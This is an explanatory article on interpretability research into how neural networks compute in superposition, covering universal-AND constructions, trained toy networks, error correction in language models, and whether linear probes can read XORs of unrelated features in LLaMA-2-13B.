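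The thresholds make the outputs exact, so errors can't accumulate when such layers are chained. But the main result allows only two active inputs, which make at most one AND true, so a second layer of ANDs would always output 0. Useful chains need the extension to v active inputs, which multiplies the width by a factor of order v·2^v·log m. For v = 10, this is over 10,000 even without the log m term, while the corresponding factor in Hänni and colleagues' theorem is 100.

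Some limit on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with observing that if a single layer could compute an arbitrary list of ANDs without such a limit, using even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture is a standard assumption about how fast any algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

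### Why universal AND can be smaller

Universal AND appears to break the lower bound. The layer of 10,000 neurons in the earlier example made about 50 million ANDs readable on typical inputs. It has 100 million possible connections, each on or off, so 100 million bits are enough to describe it. But describing an ordered list of 50 million ANDs takes 1.2 billion bits.

Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier version of universal AND beats their bound, and mention that its inputs and outputs were not in superposition. That can't be the whole explanation, because their bound makes no assumption about how inputs and outputs are stored. A remark in their appendix resolves the discrepancy by clarifying that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, not to any particular task.

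Universal AND is one particular task. To see the bound disappear, we can take 10,000 features and count the bits that choose the pairs separately from the bits that order them.

| ANDs on the list | Bits to choose the pairs | Bits to fix their order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 million | 18.5 million |
| 25 million | 50 million | 578 million |
| 45 million | 23 million | 1.08 billion |
| All 49,995,000 | 0 | 1.21 billion |

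When the list contains every pair, there is no choice about which pairs to include. Specifying an arbitrary order for them still takes 1.21 billion bits, but universal AND doesn't need an arbitrary order, because its readouts can follow any fixed scheme. The same random connections serve all the readouts.

If a later layer uses a million particular ANDs, each in a particular place, its own weights have to select them, and the count then applies to those weights. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a fair comparison has to include the resources for encoding and readout. They add that exactness can't explain the difference, since any readout with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after a threshold.

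The bound doesn't limit what one trained language model computes, because a trained model is a single function and may have a short description. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the argument by showing that training on differently shuffled copies of a text produces different functions, but they don't attempt a proof. The bound does limit how far an architecture can be shrunk if it must still be able to learn any task in the family.

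### From logic gates to small networks

An AND gate is a very small network, and the same methods can pack larger ones. Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel sketched how in 2024, but they miscalculated how errors spread over several layers, and the errors in their design would have grown too fast. In *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq changed the design and redid the calculation.

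They place T small networks, each w neurons wide, inside one network of width d with the same number of layers. At most s of the small networks are active on any input. Up to logarithms, the number that fits is about

T ≈ d² / (s²w²).

Each small network has w² weights per layer and the large one has d², so together the small networks can have about as many weights as the large one, apart from the factor s². With d = 10,000, w = 10 and s = 5, the formula gives 40,000 small networks, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. If each small network had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit.

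The new design copies each small neuron onto several neurons of the large network, and the readout averages the copies. Neurons from two different small networks share at most one neuron of the large network. The assignment changes at random from layer to layer, so the same networks don't keep interfering with each other.

The noise takes a roundabout route. We can measure it as a squared error, in units where an active network's signal is about 1.

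1. Each active network leaks about w/d into any given inactive network, so s of them leak sw/d.
2. The weights of the inactive networks are still in place, and the next layer applies them to the leaked signal.
3. Each of the roughly T inactive networks then leaks a fraction w/d of its noise back into the active ones. The total is T × (w/d) × (sw/d) = sTw²/d².

In the example with 10,000 small networks, the squared error is 0.05, which is an error of about 0.22. Each further layer adds about the same squared error to the active networks, so the error doubles to about 0.45 by the fifth layer.

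This estimate assumes that small noise doesn't affect an inactive network, because its neurons are far enough below the kink of the ReLU to stay at 0. Without this suppression, Linsefors and Bushnaq find that the errors would grow by a factor of √(Tw/d) at every layer, or about 3.2 in the example. They say any small network can be modified to tolerate noise in this way, but they don't show how. They also acknowledge that their assumptions require negative biases, which their formulas leave out. Linsefors found more details of this kind when building a small example by hand. A later application, *Rotations in Superposition*, spread each signal that marks a small network as active over six pairs of neurons. Using more pairs would have required letting two small networks overlap in more than one neuron.

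All of these designs remove noise with the flat parts of an activation function, where a small change in the input leaves the output unchanged. This doesn't require most neurons to be silent, because the combination ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is also flat for x above 1, where both of its neurons are active. This matters because the neurons in GPT-2's layers are active about 20% of the time, far more often than in the design of Linsefors and Bushnaq. They predict that each circuit in a real network uses only a small share of a layer's neurons, since any neuron that passes on a circuit's signal also passes on noise.

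The noise that comes back from inactive networks first appears in the second layer. A toy network with only one layer of computation is never exposed to this noise, so it may learn a solution that would fail in a deeper network. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore suggest adding noise to the inputs of such toy networks to imitate the conditions in later layers.

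## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The layers described so far have weights that a person designed or drew at random. Training instead adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce an average error, called the loss, and may never produce any of these designs. To see what it does produce, researchers have trained small networks to compute more functions than they have neurons and then examined the weights.

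### Absolute values with too few neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value |x| of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per input, but the networks had only 40. Each input counted 80% as much in the loss as the one before.

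Each neuron served a single input when the inputs were dense, but many neurons served several when the inputs were sparse enough. The neurons for the most important inputs still tended to serve only one, while many others had one primary input with a large weight and a few secondary inputs with small weights.

Elhage and colleagues worked out most of the mechanism in a network with a limited amount of superposition. Suppose one neuron handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, x₁ = 1 would give the correct |x₁| but also add a false 1 to the output for x₂, and x₂ = −1 would cause the same error in the other direction. The trained network instead used weights of different sizes, such as input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2.

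- If x₂ = −1, the neuron outputs 1/2. The output for x₂ receives 1, which is correct, and the output for x₁ receives only a false 1/4.
- If x₁ = 1, the neuron outputs 2. The output for x₁ receives 1, which is correct, but the output for x₂ receives a false 4.

A second neuron makes this tradeoff worthwhile. It responds to positive x₁ and subtracts a large amount from the output for x₂. That output ends in a ReLU, so a negative total becomes 0, which is correct when x₂ is absent. The network gets x₂ wrong when both inputs are present, but this is rare because the inputs are sparse.

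It is hard to say how much extra computation this arrangement allows. Making the inputs sparser also changes the task, so Elhage and colleagues could not compare the losses of networks with more and less superposition.

### A gain with the wrong cause

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. Without superposition, the best simple strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50. If an active input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of them gives 1/12, or about 0.083 per active input. The trained network beat this baseline with an error of about 0.06, and its weights didn't favour any particular half of the inputs.

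It therefore seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation because they suspected it might differ from computation in superposition.

The gain turned out to come from a detail of the architecture. The network stored its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output, where the network read each input back along its own direction. These directions overlap slightly, so the readings contained interference. The target contained none, which left the neurons with two jobs, computing the ReLUs and correcting the readings. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, split the target for the neurons into these two parts:

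y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

The second effect of M made the network look better. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage over the baseline grew with the size of M, up to a point, and vanished when they removed M. It also vanished when they trained a network with M and then continued training without it.

A clue to the reason is that the weights lay mostly within 50 of the 100 directions in the input space, the ones along which M adds most to the target. A ReLU is half linear, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. M strengthens the linear half along the 50 directions that the neurons covered and partly cancels it along most of the others, so ignoring those others adds less error than it otherwise would. Without M, ignoring any direction would add the same error.

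This is only a partial explanation, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism. A solution they built from M alone beat the baseline by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, an efficient method for computing ReLUs should have kept its advantage when the target was reduced to ReLUs alone.

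### Changing the loss

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both of these studies, returned to the task with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection and trained 50 neurons to output ReLU(x) for 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time. When trained with squared error, the network computed ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the rest.

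They then trained the same network to minimise the fourth power of the error, and it handled all 100 inputs about equally well. They measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the error across inputs by its mean. A network that handles half its inputs perfectly and ignores the other half scores 1. The network trained on squared error scored 0.999, while networks trained with exponents from 2.5 to 8 scored between 0.028 and 0.046.

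The exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. If we replace one error of 1 with 25 errors of 0.2, the sum of the squares is still 1, but the sum of the fourth powers falls to 0.04.

The weights of the fourth-power network form a simple code in which each input has strong positive weights (about 0.34) to between five and seven neurons and slightly negative weights (about −0.02) to all the others. Each neuron has strong positive weights from 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights are close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

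Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by intervening on the network.

- They took the activations that one input produced and moved them onto another input's neurons. For every pair of inputs with equally long codes, the largest output switched to the second input. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the input, and the exact activations matter much less.
- They replaced the output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse, which raised the loss by only 15%.
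- They rebuilt the whole network from the list of which neurons serve which input and just three numbers: one value for the strong weights, one for the weak weights and one scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Serving only half the inputs gives a loss 28 times as high.

The particular code hardly matters as long as its overlaps are small and even. A hand-designed code chosen this way, with five neurons per input, did as well as the trained code when both used only three numbers. Random codes of the same length, not chosen this way, had 1.9 times the trained network's loss. The main thing Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not explain is why the strong weights vary in size. Neurons that serve more inputs have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

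We can use this description to estimate the error that sharing causes. Fifty neurons can preserve at most 50 of the 100 input dimensions, so the unscaled pseudoinverse returns, on average, about half of an active input's value to the correct output. It also leaks some of the value into the other 99 outputs, and the squared leaks sum to about 0.25. The trained network scales its outputs up until the correct one receives 0.81 of the true value, which raises that sum to about 0.66. For an input of 1, the total squared error is then roughly 0.7, compared with an average of 0.5 for a network that handles half the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Ignoring half the inputs therefore gives a lower squared error. But a typical leak is only about 0.08, and its fourth power is negligible.

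Whether 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLUs therefore depends on how much harm many small errors do. They do little harm in this network because no later layer uses the outputs. A further layer would add these errors together, and the network has no error-correction step to remove them first. The code resembles the random sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' constructions, but it handles continuous values and lacks their guarantee for every allowed input.

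Squared error doesn't always rule out neuron sharing. The absolute-value networks shared neurons under squared error, perhaps because the ReLU at each output removed negative interference. The compressed-computation network has linear outputs, so positive and negative errors both increase its loss.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a tiny ReLU network trained on a different task, picking out a few items from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. A Bloom filter records a set compactly in a list of bits. Each item switches on a few fixed positions, and an item is probably in the set if all of its positions are on. Gibson's network likewise assigned a few neurons to each item and marked the neurons of every active item. Gibson could not fully explain the network and cautioned against drawing direct conclusions from it about larger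 models.

### Networks trained on ANDs

The constructions in the earlier sections compute ANDs, so networks trained on ANDs allow a closer comparison. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate formulas such as "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)". They wanted to know whether training finds anything like the output channels Adler and Shavit designed, in which both inputs in a pair feed into the same set of neurons.

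Trained networks do compute in superposition. Adler and colleagues looked only at whether each weight was positive, negative or zero. They found pairs of inputs with matching patterns much more often than chance would predict, and the patterns emerged gradually during training. Each neuron in a channel computes a soft version of AND, ReLU(a + b − c), where c is learned in training. For some of the networks, they could recover the whole computation from the signs of the weights alone, without running the network.

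As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer keep the overlap between channels small, and their accuracy broke down. Adler and colleagues saw no sign of an alternative strategy. Most of these networks also had an easier task than universal AND. A formula has a single yes-or-no answer, so the network doesn't have to make each AND readable on its own, and a false positive for one AND doesn't change the answer when another is true.

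Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND itself. In the main setting, 100 features, three active at a time, fed into 1,000 neurons, and a trained linear readout had to produce the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. The loss was squared error, weighted so that the three groups of pairs (both features on, one on, neither on) contributed equally.

Training produced dense connections in place of the sparse ones in the theory. Each neuron's weights took only two values, roughly 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features a and b, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on a and b. The table gives the output of each class with a bias of 0.05 and no other features active.

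| Active | Both weights 0.1 | a: 0.1, b: −0.25 | a: −0.25, b: 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last classes, subtract the two middle ones and multiply by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other active features shift each neuron up or down, but the readout averages over all 1,000 neurons, so most of this noise cancels.

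Newgas argues that training favours dense connections because they give each readout more neurons to average. In the sparse design, a readout uses only the neurons that connect to both features. That design makes it easier to prove a limit on the worst error, but training reduces the average error. Newgas also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

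The comparison with the theory is less clear at this size. With the connection probability from Hänni and colleagues' proof, even taking its logarithms as natural, each neuron would connect to about 67% of the features here, so their design would not be sparse either. The experiment doesn't show whether training would still produce dense connections in a layer large enough for their design to be sparse.

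With ten or more active features, and especially with few neurons, some of the networks output about 0.4(a + b), a roughly linear guess, instead of computing AND. In another run, Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and still found a similar pattern of readouts, so an accurate readout doesn't show that training built a circuit for it.

### Looking for error correction in language models

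These experiments show that training can find shared codes for computation, and that the outcome depends on the loss, the task and the sparsity of the inputs. The networks analysed in detail have a single hidden layer and features that the experimenters chose, so they provide little evidence about a language model with dozens of layers that learned to predict text. Researchers don't know such a model's true features, and they can't simply count its functions and compare the total with its number of neurons.

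One alternative is to look for error correction, which the theory requires in deep networks. The activation plateaus in GPT-2 small are only weak evidence for it, because a network could resist small changes for other reasons. Error correction for superposition should suppress noise while letting features through.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction on six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much rotation it took to substantially change activations near the end of the model. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

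Let u and v be the sizes of a push along the two directions, each measured in units of the push that is just large enough on its own. The mixtures that are just large enough lie close to the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, an equal mixture of the two directions must be as large as a push along either one alone to have the same effect, so neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, the mixture must be larger than the single push, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions. A response with p = 2 can single out at most as many independent directions as there are dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition.

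In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, they found the following values.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Chosen for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Greatest variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
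| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The contrasts come from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. The contrasts and the autoencoder's directions are the best available candidates for features, and they have the highest values. The differences between unrelated prompts are the most demanding control because, like the contrasts, they come from real activations, but they don't isolate a concept. The result for contrasts also held in the other five models.

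The effect is small. At the median for contrasts, p = 2.30, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure push, compared with 41% if the model responded to each direction independently. However, the candidate directions may be imperfect. In a toy error-correcting network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the test directions until their cosine with the true features was about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

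Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other explanations. Normal activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may push stray activations back towards it. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest values of p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

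*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a related effect in a language model. After researchers added a steering vector to the activations, the difference from a normal run shrank over the following layers. Steering vectors are meant to change what the model writes, so this looks more like general damping than a filter that removes noise and keeps features.

Even selective error correction would not show that a language model computes more functions than it has neurons, because a model that only stored features in superposition could also benefit from removing interference. The argument that models also compute in superposition is still mostly indirect. To associate Neil Armstrong with the moon and Louis Armstrong with the trumpet, a model has to combine a first name with a surname, which is an AND. If it has learned more facts of this kind than it has neurons, it can't use a separate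 neuron for each.

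## Do language models linearly represent XORs of unrelated features?

Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported that linear probes could read the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model almost perfectly. Marks, an interpretability researcher, had expected his experiment to show the opposite. Such XORs have no evident use to a model, unlike the combination of a first name and a surname, which helps it recall the right facts about Neil or Louis Armstrong.

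### How the question arose

The experiment came from an argument about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model represents as true without labelled examples. CCS turns each question into two prompts, one that answers it "true" and one that answers it "false", and looks for a linear probe that gives opposite outputs for the two prompts. A probe that only detects the word "true" would do this perfectly, so CCS first subtracts the average activations of the "true" prompts from each "true" prompt's activations, and does the same for the "false" prompts.

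Google DeepMind's paper on the challenges of unsupervised knowledge discovery argued that CCS can easily find something other than truth. In one test, the researchers randomly added either "banana" or "shed" to each question, and CCS learned a probe that depended on which word was added.

A probe for has_banana XOR has_true, where has_true is 1 for prompts that answer "true", meets the CCS requirement that the two prompts in a pair get opposite outputs. On a "banana" question it gives 0 for the "true" prompt and 1 for the "false" prompt, and on a "shed" question it gives the reverse. A probe for "banana" alone would give both prompts the same output, because they contain the same random word. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove the XOR, because the XOR equals 1 on half the prompts in each group.

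But CCS uses a linear probe, so this explanation works only if the XOR is linearly readable. Marks doubted that it was. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that his team had seen the XOR in plots of the activations. He also suggested that a model might store it because separate directions for a, b and a XOR b make every Boolean function of a and b linearly readable.

Shah made this claim only for the case his team had studied. He guessed that models often compute XORs of features, but called that speculation and did not expect it to hold for all pairs. Marks tested a much stronger version, which he named the representation of arbitrary XORs, or RAX. In its strongest form, RAX holds that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if the XOR is of no use to the model. For example, if one layer represents "has positive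 sentiment" and "is about soccer", a later layer would represent "has positive sentiment or is about soccer, but not both".

Here, a model "linearly represents" a feature if some linear probe can classify it accurately, although Marks would normally also require the model to use the probe's direction. RAX therefore requires a probe to classify sample sentences accurately, but its output need not be within ε of the feature's value. Marks still found RAX hard to believe, partly because it implies far more features than anyone had counted and seems to imply that probes will fail on new kinds of data.

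### Alice, Bob and the cities

Marks used two lists of 1,500 statements each from his earlier work on how models represent truth. One list contains statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the other contains their negations. Half the statements in each list are true. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three Boolean features: whether it is true, whether it is negated, and which name precedes it.

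- has_alice is 1 if the statement starts with "Alice:".
- has_not is 1 if it contains the word "not".
- label is 1 if it is true.

Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. He recorded the 5,120 activations after layer 14 at the last token (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The last token is always a full stop, so a probe can detect has_alice or has_not there only if the model has carried that information forward from earlier in the sentence.

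Marks then used logistic regression to train a separate probe for each feature and each XOR. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the activations through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. He trained each probe on 80% of each list, 2,400 statements in total, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 600.

The probes classified the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks considered the result for has_alice XOR has_not the most important because he could not think of a natural meaning for this feature or any use the model might have for it.

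Marks found the same thing in two variations. In one, he put "Alice" or "Bob" at the end of the statement and read the activations at that name. In the other, the model generated random text, and he appended "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", with has_true and has_banana as the features. These are similar to the pair that started the argument.

Marks also applied principal component analysis to the activations for the city statements. This method doesn't use labels, and it finds the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order. The feature has_not appeared along the first direction and has_alice along the third. Their XOR only started to appear around the sixth, and one reader noted that the two XOR groups still looked partly mixed in the plot. The XOR therefore accounts for much less of the variation in the activations than either feature does, but it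 shows up even with a method that can't overfit to the XOR labels.

### What a probe can score without an XOR

A probe with access only to a and b can score at most 75% on a balanced XOR, which it does by computing OR. This limit also applies when the activations vary for other reasons, as long as a and b each add a fixed direction and the other variation is the same for all four combinations of a and b.

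To see why, suppose that the presence of b raises the probe's score whether or not a is present. When a is absent, the XOR is true exactly when b is present, so the probe can be right every time. When a is present, the XOR is true only when b is absent, but the probe outputs "yes" at least as often with b as without it, so it is right at most half the time. Its average accuracy across the two cases is therefore at most 75%. If b lowers the score instead, the same argument applies with the two cases swapped.

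The 75% is an upper limit, and a probe without access to an XOR may score well below it. Logistic regression minimises a penalty on the predicted probabilities, not the number of corners it gets wrong. For a balanced XOR of two independent features, that penalty is lowest when the probe ignores both and always predicts 1/2. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed two Boolean features in a 64-dimensional space and trained a linear probe to detect whether they were equal, which is the negation of XOR. It scored 50.1%, while a probe that could also use products of the coordinates scored 100%.

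The ceiling also depends on how common each of the four combinations is. A linear probe can get the three most common ones right and err only on the rarest, so if the rarest makes up 5% of the data, the probe can score 95% on the XOR even if the activations contain no XOR feature. Marks's city data were roughly balanced, so near-perfect accuracy there means that the activations depend on the two features in some way beyond a sum.

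In a further control, Marks subtracted the average activations of the negated statements from the activations of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without "not". A linear probe could then no longer read has_not accurately, but probes could still read has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label.

If has_alice and has_not each added only a fixed direction, this subtraction would remove the has_not direction. The probe's score would then depend only on has_alice, which doesn't help predict the XOR, so the probe's maximum accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%. An XOR probe that is accurate after the subtraction therefore can't just be computing OR.

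### Few sentences and many dimensions

A linear probe with 5,120 dimensions can usually fit any labels on 2,400 training statements, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy would therefore be no evidence for RAX, and only accuracy on the 600 held-out statements counts. If a probe's true accuracy were 75%, its score on those statements would typically differ from 75% by about 1.8 percentage points, so sampling noise can't explain a nearly perfect score.

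Another objection concerned how Marks split the data. Some of the probes he trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights scored well below 50%. If the training and test statements were independent, even a probe that had learned nothing should be right about half the time.

Marks traced this to the small, balanced dataset, in which any pattern that appears by chance in the training set is reversed in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, and five of them are true. If the training set gets all five true statements and three of the false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will get both wrong.

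This dependence lowers the score of a probe that relies on such accidents, so it can't explain high scores. Something similar applies to has_alice XOR has_not. A statement and its negation start with the same name, so they have opposite values of this XOR. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that had only memorised the city would get the test statement wrong.

In response to the objection, Marks reran the probes on 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of text generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by the most likely or 100th most likely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He saw the rerun mainly as a check that scores far below 50% don't occur with more data. He thought a deeper test would need features that are clearly readable but aren't just the presence of a particular word.

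More data did not solve the problem of having so many dimensions, either. Cover's theorem counts the ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points. It implies that a linear probe with 5,120 inputs has about a 99% chance of fitting random labels on 10,000 points in general position, so only held-out accuracy counted as evidence.

### Which of these XORs are arbitrary?

The statistical objections do not overturn the main result. But RAX also requires that the model has no use for the XORs, and some of the XORs that Marks tested have a natural meaning, so the model may have a use for them.

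| XOR | When it equals 1 | Obvious use? |
|---|---|---|
| has_not XOR label | The city really is in the country named | Yes |
| has_alice XOR label | Alice says something false, or Bob says something true | No |
| has_alice XOR has_not | Alice's statement has no "not", or Bob's has one | No |
| has_true XOR has_banana | The text ends in "true shed" or "false banana" | No |

The first row follows from the way "not" reverses a sentence's truth. "The city of Calgary is in Canada" has no "not" and is true, while "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" has a "not" and is false. In both cases the XOR is 1 and the city is in the named country. Tracking this should help a model predict text, because a city's name makes the name of its country more likely to appear.

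There is some evidence that the pairing affects a model's predictions more than truth does. The discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise* compares the truth of the negated city statements with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a larger model in the same family, assigns to their text. The correlation is −0.63, so the model tends to assign higher probability to the false statements, which are the ones in which the city and country match. For negated statements about Spanish–English translations, the correlation is −0.89.

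In this dataset, then, has_not XOR label may be the simpler feature, and the model may have to compute label by combining that feature with has_not. The success of that probe is weak evidence about whether models linearly represent arbitrary XORs.

The other three rows are better tests. Shah objected that combining a feature with has_not might still be useful, since a model has to compute how "not" changes the rest of a sentence. A model might apply the same operation to everything, even to the name of the speaker, where "not" has no obvious effect. Marks found this hypothesis sensible and offered has_true XOR has_banana as a clearer example of an XOR without a use.

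Even that pair is far from a random sample of the model's features. Marks inserted the words himself, and they vary between inputs in otherwise similar positions. One commenter predicted that models form XORs mainly among the features that stand out most in a given text. If so, Marks's design would find XORs, but a test with subtler features might not. Marks also checked only a few pairs. His results support the claim for those pairs in LLaMA-2-13B, but the strong form of RAX covers every pair in every language model.

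### Attempts to repeat the result

The comments on the post contain two weaker results. One reader took 100,000 Amazon reviews, added "Alice" or "Bob" as Marks had done, and trained probes on an internal model that the comment doesn't identify. The probes for the separate features scored above 90%. The best probe for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment reached about 75%, depending on the layer. The reader called the finding preliminary and the setting not exactly comparable.

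An OR probe would score 75% if it could read both features perfectly, but it scores lower when it can't. Suppose the name is always readable and sentiment is readable 90% of the time. The probe answers "yes" to all the Alice reviews and gets about half of them right. For the Bob reviews, its answer depends on sentiment and is right about 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so a score of 75% could reflect a weak XOR signal, though that score is still far from Marks's result.

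Another reader examined Pythia-70m, one of a family of small open models with saved copies from many points in training. The XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and only at training step 16,000. With many layers and training steps compared, one result above 75% may well be luck. It is also possible that a 70-million-parameter model computes fewer combinations of features than one with 13 billion.

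Later research has come close to the question from several directions. Newgas discussed Marks's observation in an appendix to the experiments on universal AND. A linear readout of the small network in those experiments can also recover the XOR exactly, although nobody trained the network to provide it. If B₁ and B₂ are the outputs of the two groups of neurons with opposite weights on a and b, and C is the output of the group with negative weights on both, then

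a XOR b = (20/3)B₁ + (20/3)B₂ − (40/3)C.

When only feature a is active, for example, one of the B groups outputs 0.15 and the other two output 0, so the weighted sum is 1. The largest coefficient in this readout is about 13, compared with 4 in the readout for a alone. The example confirms that an XOR can be readable even when the network wasn't trained to compute it. But Newgas trained the network on the ANDs of all pairs, which make the XORs readable, so we can't infer from it whether XORs are also readable in a language model.

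Lee and Kondor studied subject-verb agreement in real language models, Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m. A subject and a verb agree in number when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the negation of an XOR. They trained 30 linear probes for properties of single words and applied each one to the subject and to the verb, which gave 60 scores. They then trained a second classifier to predict agreement from those scores.

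They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (random guessing gives 0.5). A linear classifier reached 0.73 to 0.76 across the three models, while a second classifier that could multiply two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. On a harder target, the XOR of agreement with whether the verb was in the past tense, the linear classifier reached 0.61 to 0.64 and the second about 0.80.

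This result is not evidence against RAX, because the design could not have detected the kind of XOR that Marks found. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so the model never processed them together and could not compute anything about the pair. Any linear classifier on the 60 scores adds one term for the subject and one for the verb, and such a sum can't express an XOR. The linear classifier probably beat chance because singular and plural words are not equally common.

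In another test, Lee and Kondor defined a policy mismatch as a model either complying with a risky request or refusing a harmless one, which is the XOR of risk and refusal. The four combinations of risk and refusal were imbalanced, which let a linear classifier reach an AUROC of 0.906 using just one score for risk and one for refusal. A high score on a task with XOR labels is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the XOR linearly, unless the four combinations are balanced.

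XORs of many inputs can also become linearly readable when a model needs them. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that had learned to follow sequences of rearrangements of three objects. The sequences ranged from 5 to 100 steps. Each rearrangement is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the parity of the whole sequence is the XOR of the parities of its steps. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so a probe that could read only the parity would give the correct order a probability of 1/3, double the chance level. In some of the models, a linear probe at around the second layer gave it about that probability. Parity helps the model find the final order, so this result shows that a trained model can make an XOR of many inputs readable when it is useful for the task, but not that models do so when it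 isn't.

A direct test would repeat Marks's design with balanced, unrelated features and enough data to rule out overfitting. No such test on a current model seems to have been published. The near-perfect accuracies come from a 2023 model, and the only close replications, reported in two brief comments, found a much weaker effect or none.

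## Why would an XOR that the model does not need be readable?

An XOR becomes readable as a side effect if the presence of one feature even slightly changes how the network represents another.

### The interaction between two features

We can sort a model's inputs into four groups by their values of a and b, and average the activations within each group. Four vectors are always enough to describe the four averages:

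h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w.

Here h₀ is the average when both features are absent, u is the change when only a is present, and v is the change when only b is present. The vector w is the part of the average for both features that u and v fail to explain. If h(1, 0) stands for the average when a is present and b is absent, and so on, then

w = h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0).

If w is zero, each feature only adds its own direction. The averages then form a parallelogram, so no hyperplane separates XOR, for the same reason that no line does on the square.

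Now suppose that u and v point along different lines, and that w points at least partly out of the plane they span. The fourth corner then lies off the plane. A weighted sum whose weights are perpendicular to u and v but not to w has one value at the first three corners and a different value at the fourth, so it gives AND, and a + b − 2(a AND b) then gives XOR. This works however short w is. If w lies within the plane, it has to be large for XOR to be separable. For example, if w = −k(u + v), the fourth corner moves back towards the first as k grows, and XOR becomes separable only when k exceeds 1/2.

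It doesn't matter what produces w, either. A commenter on Marks's post pointed out that XOR also becomes linearly readable when the model represents any Boolean function of a and b that can't be written as a term for a plus a term for b. Ten of the sixteen functions qualify, including every version of AND and OR.

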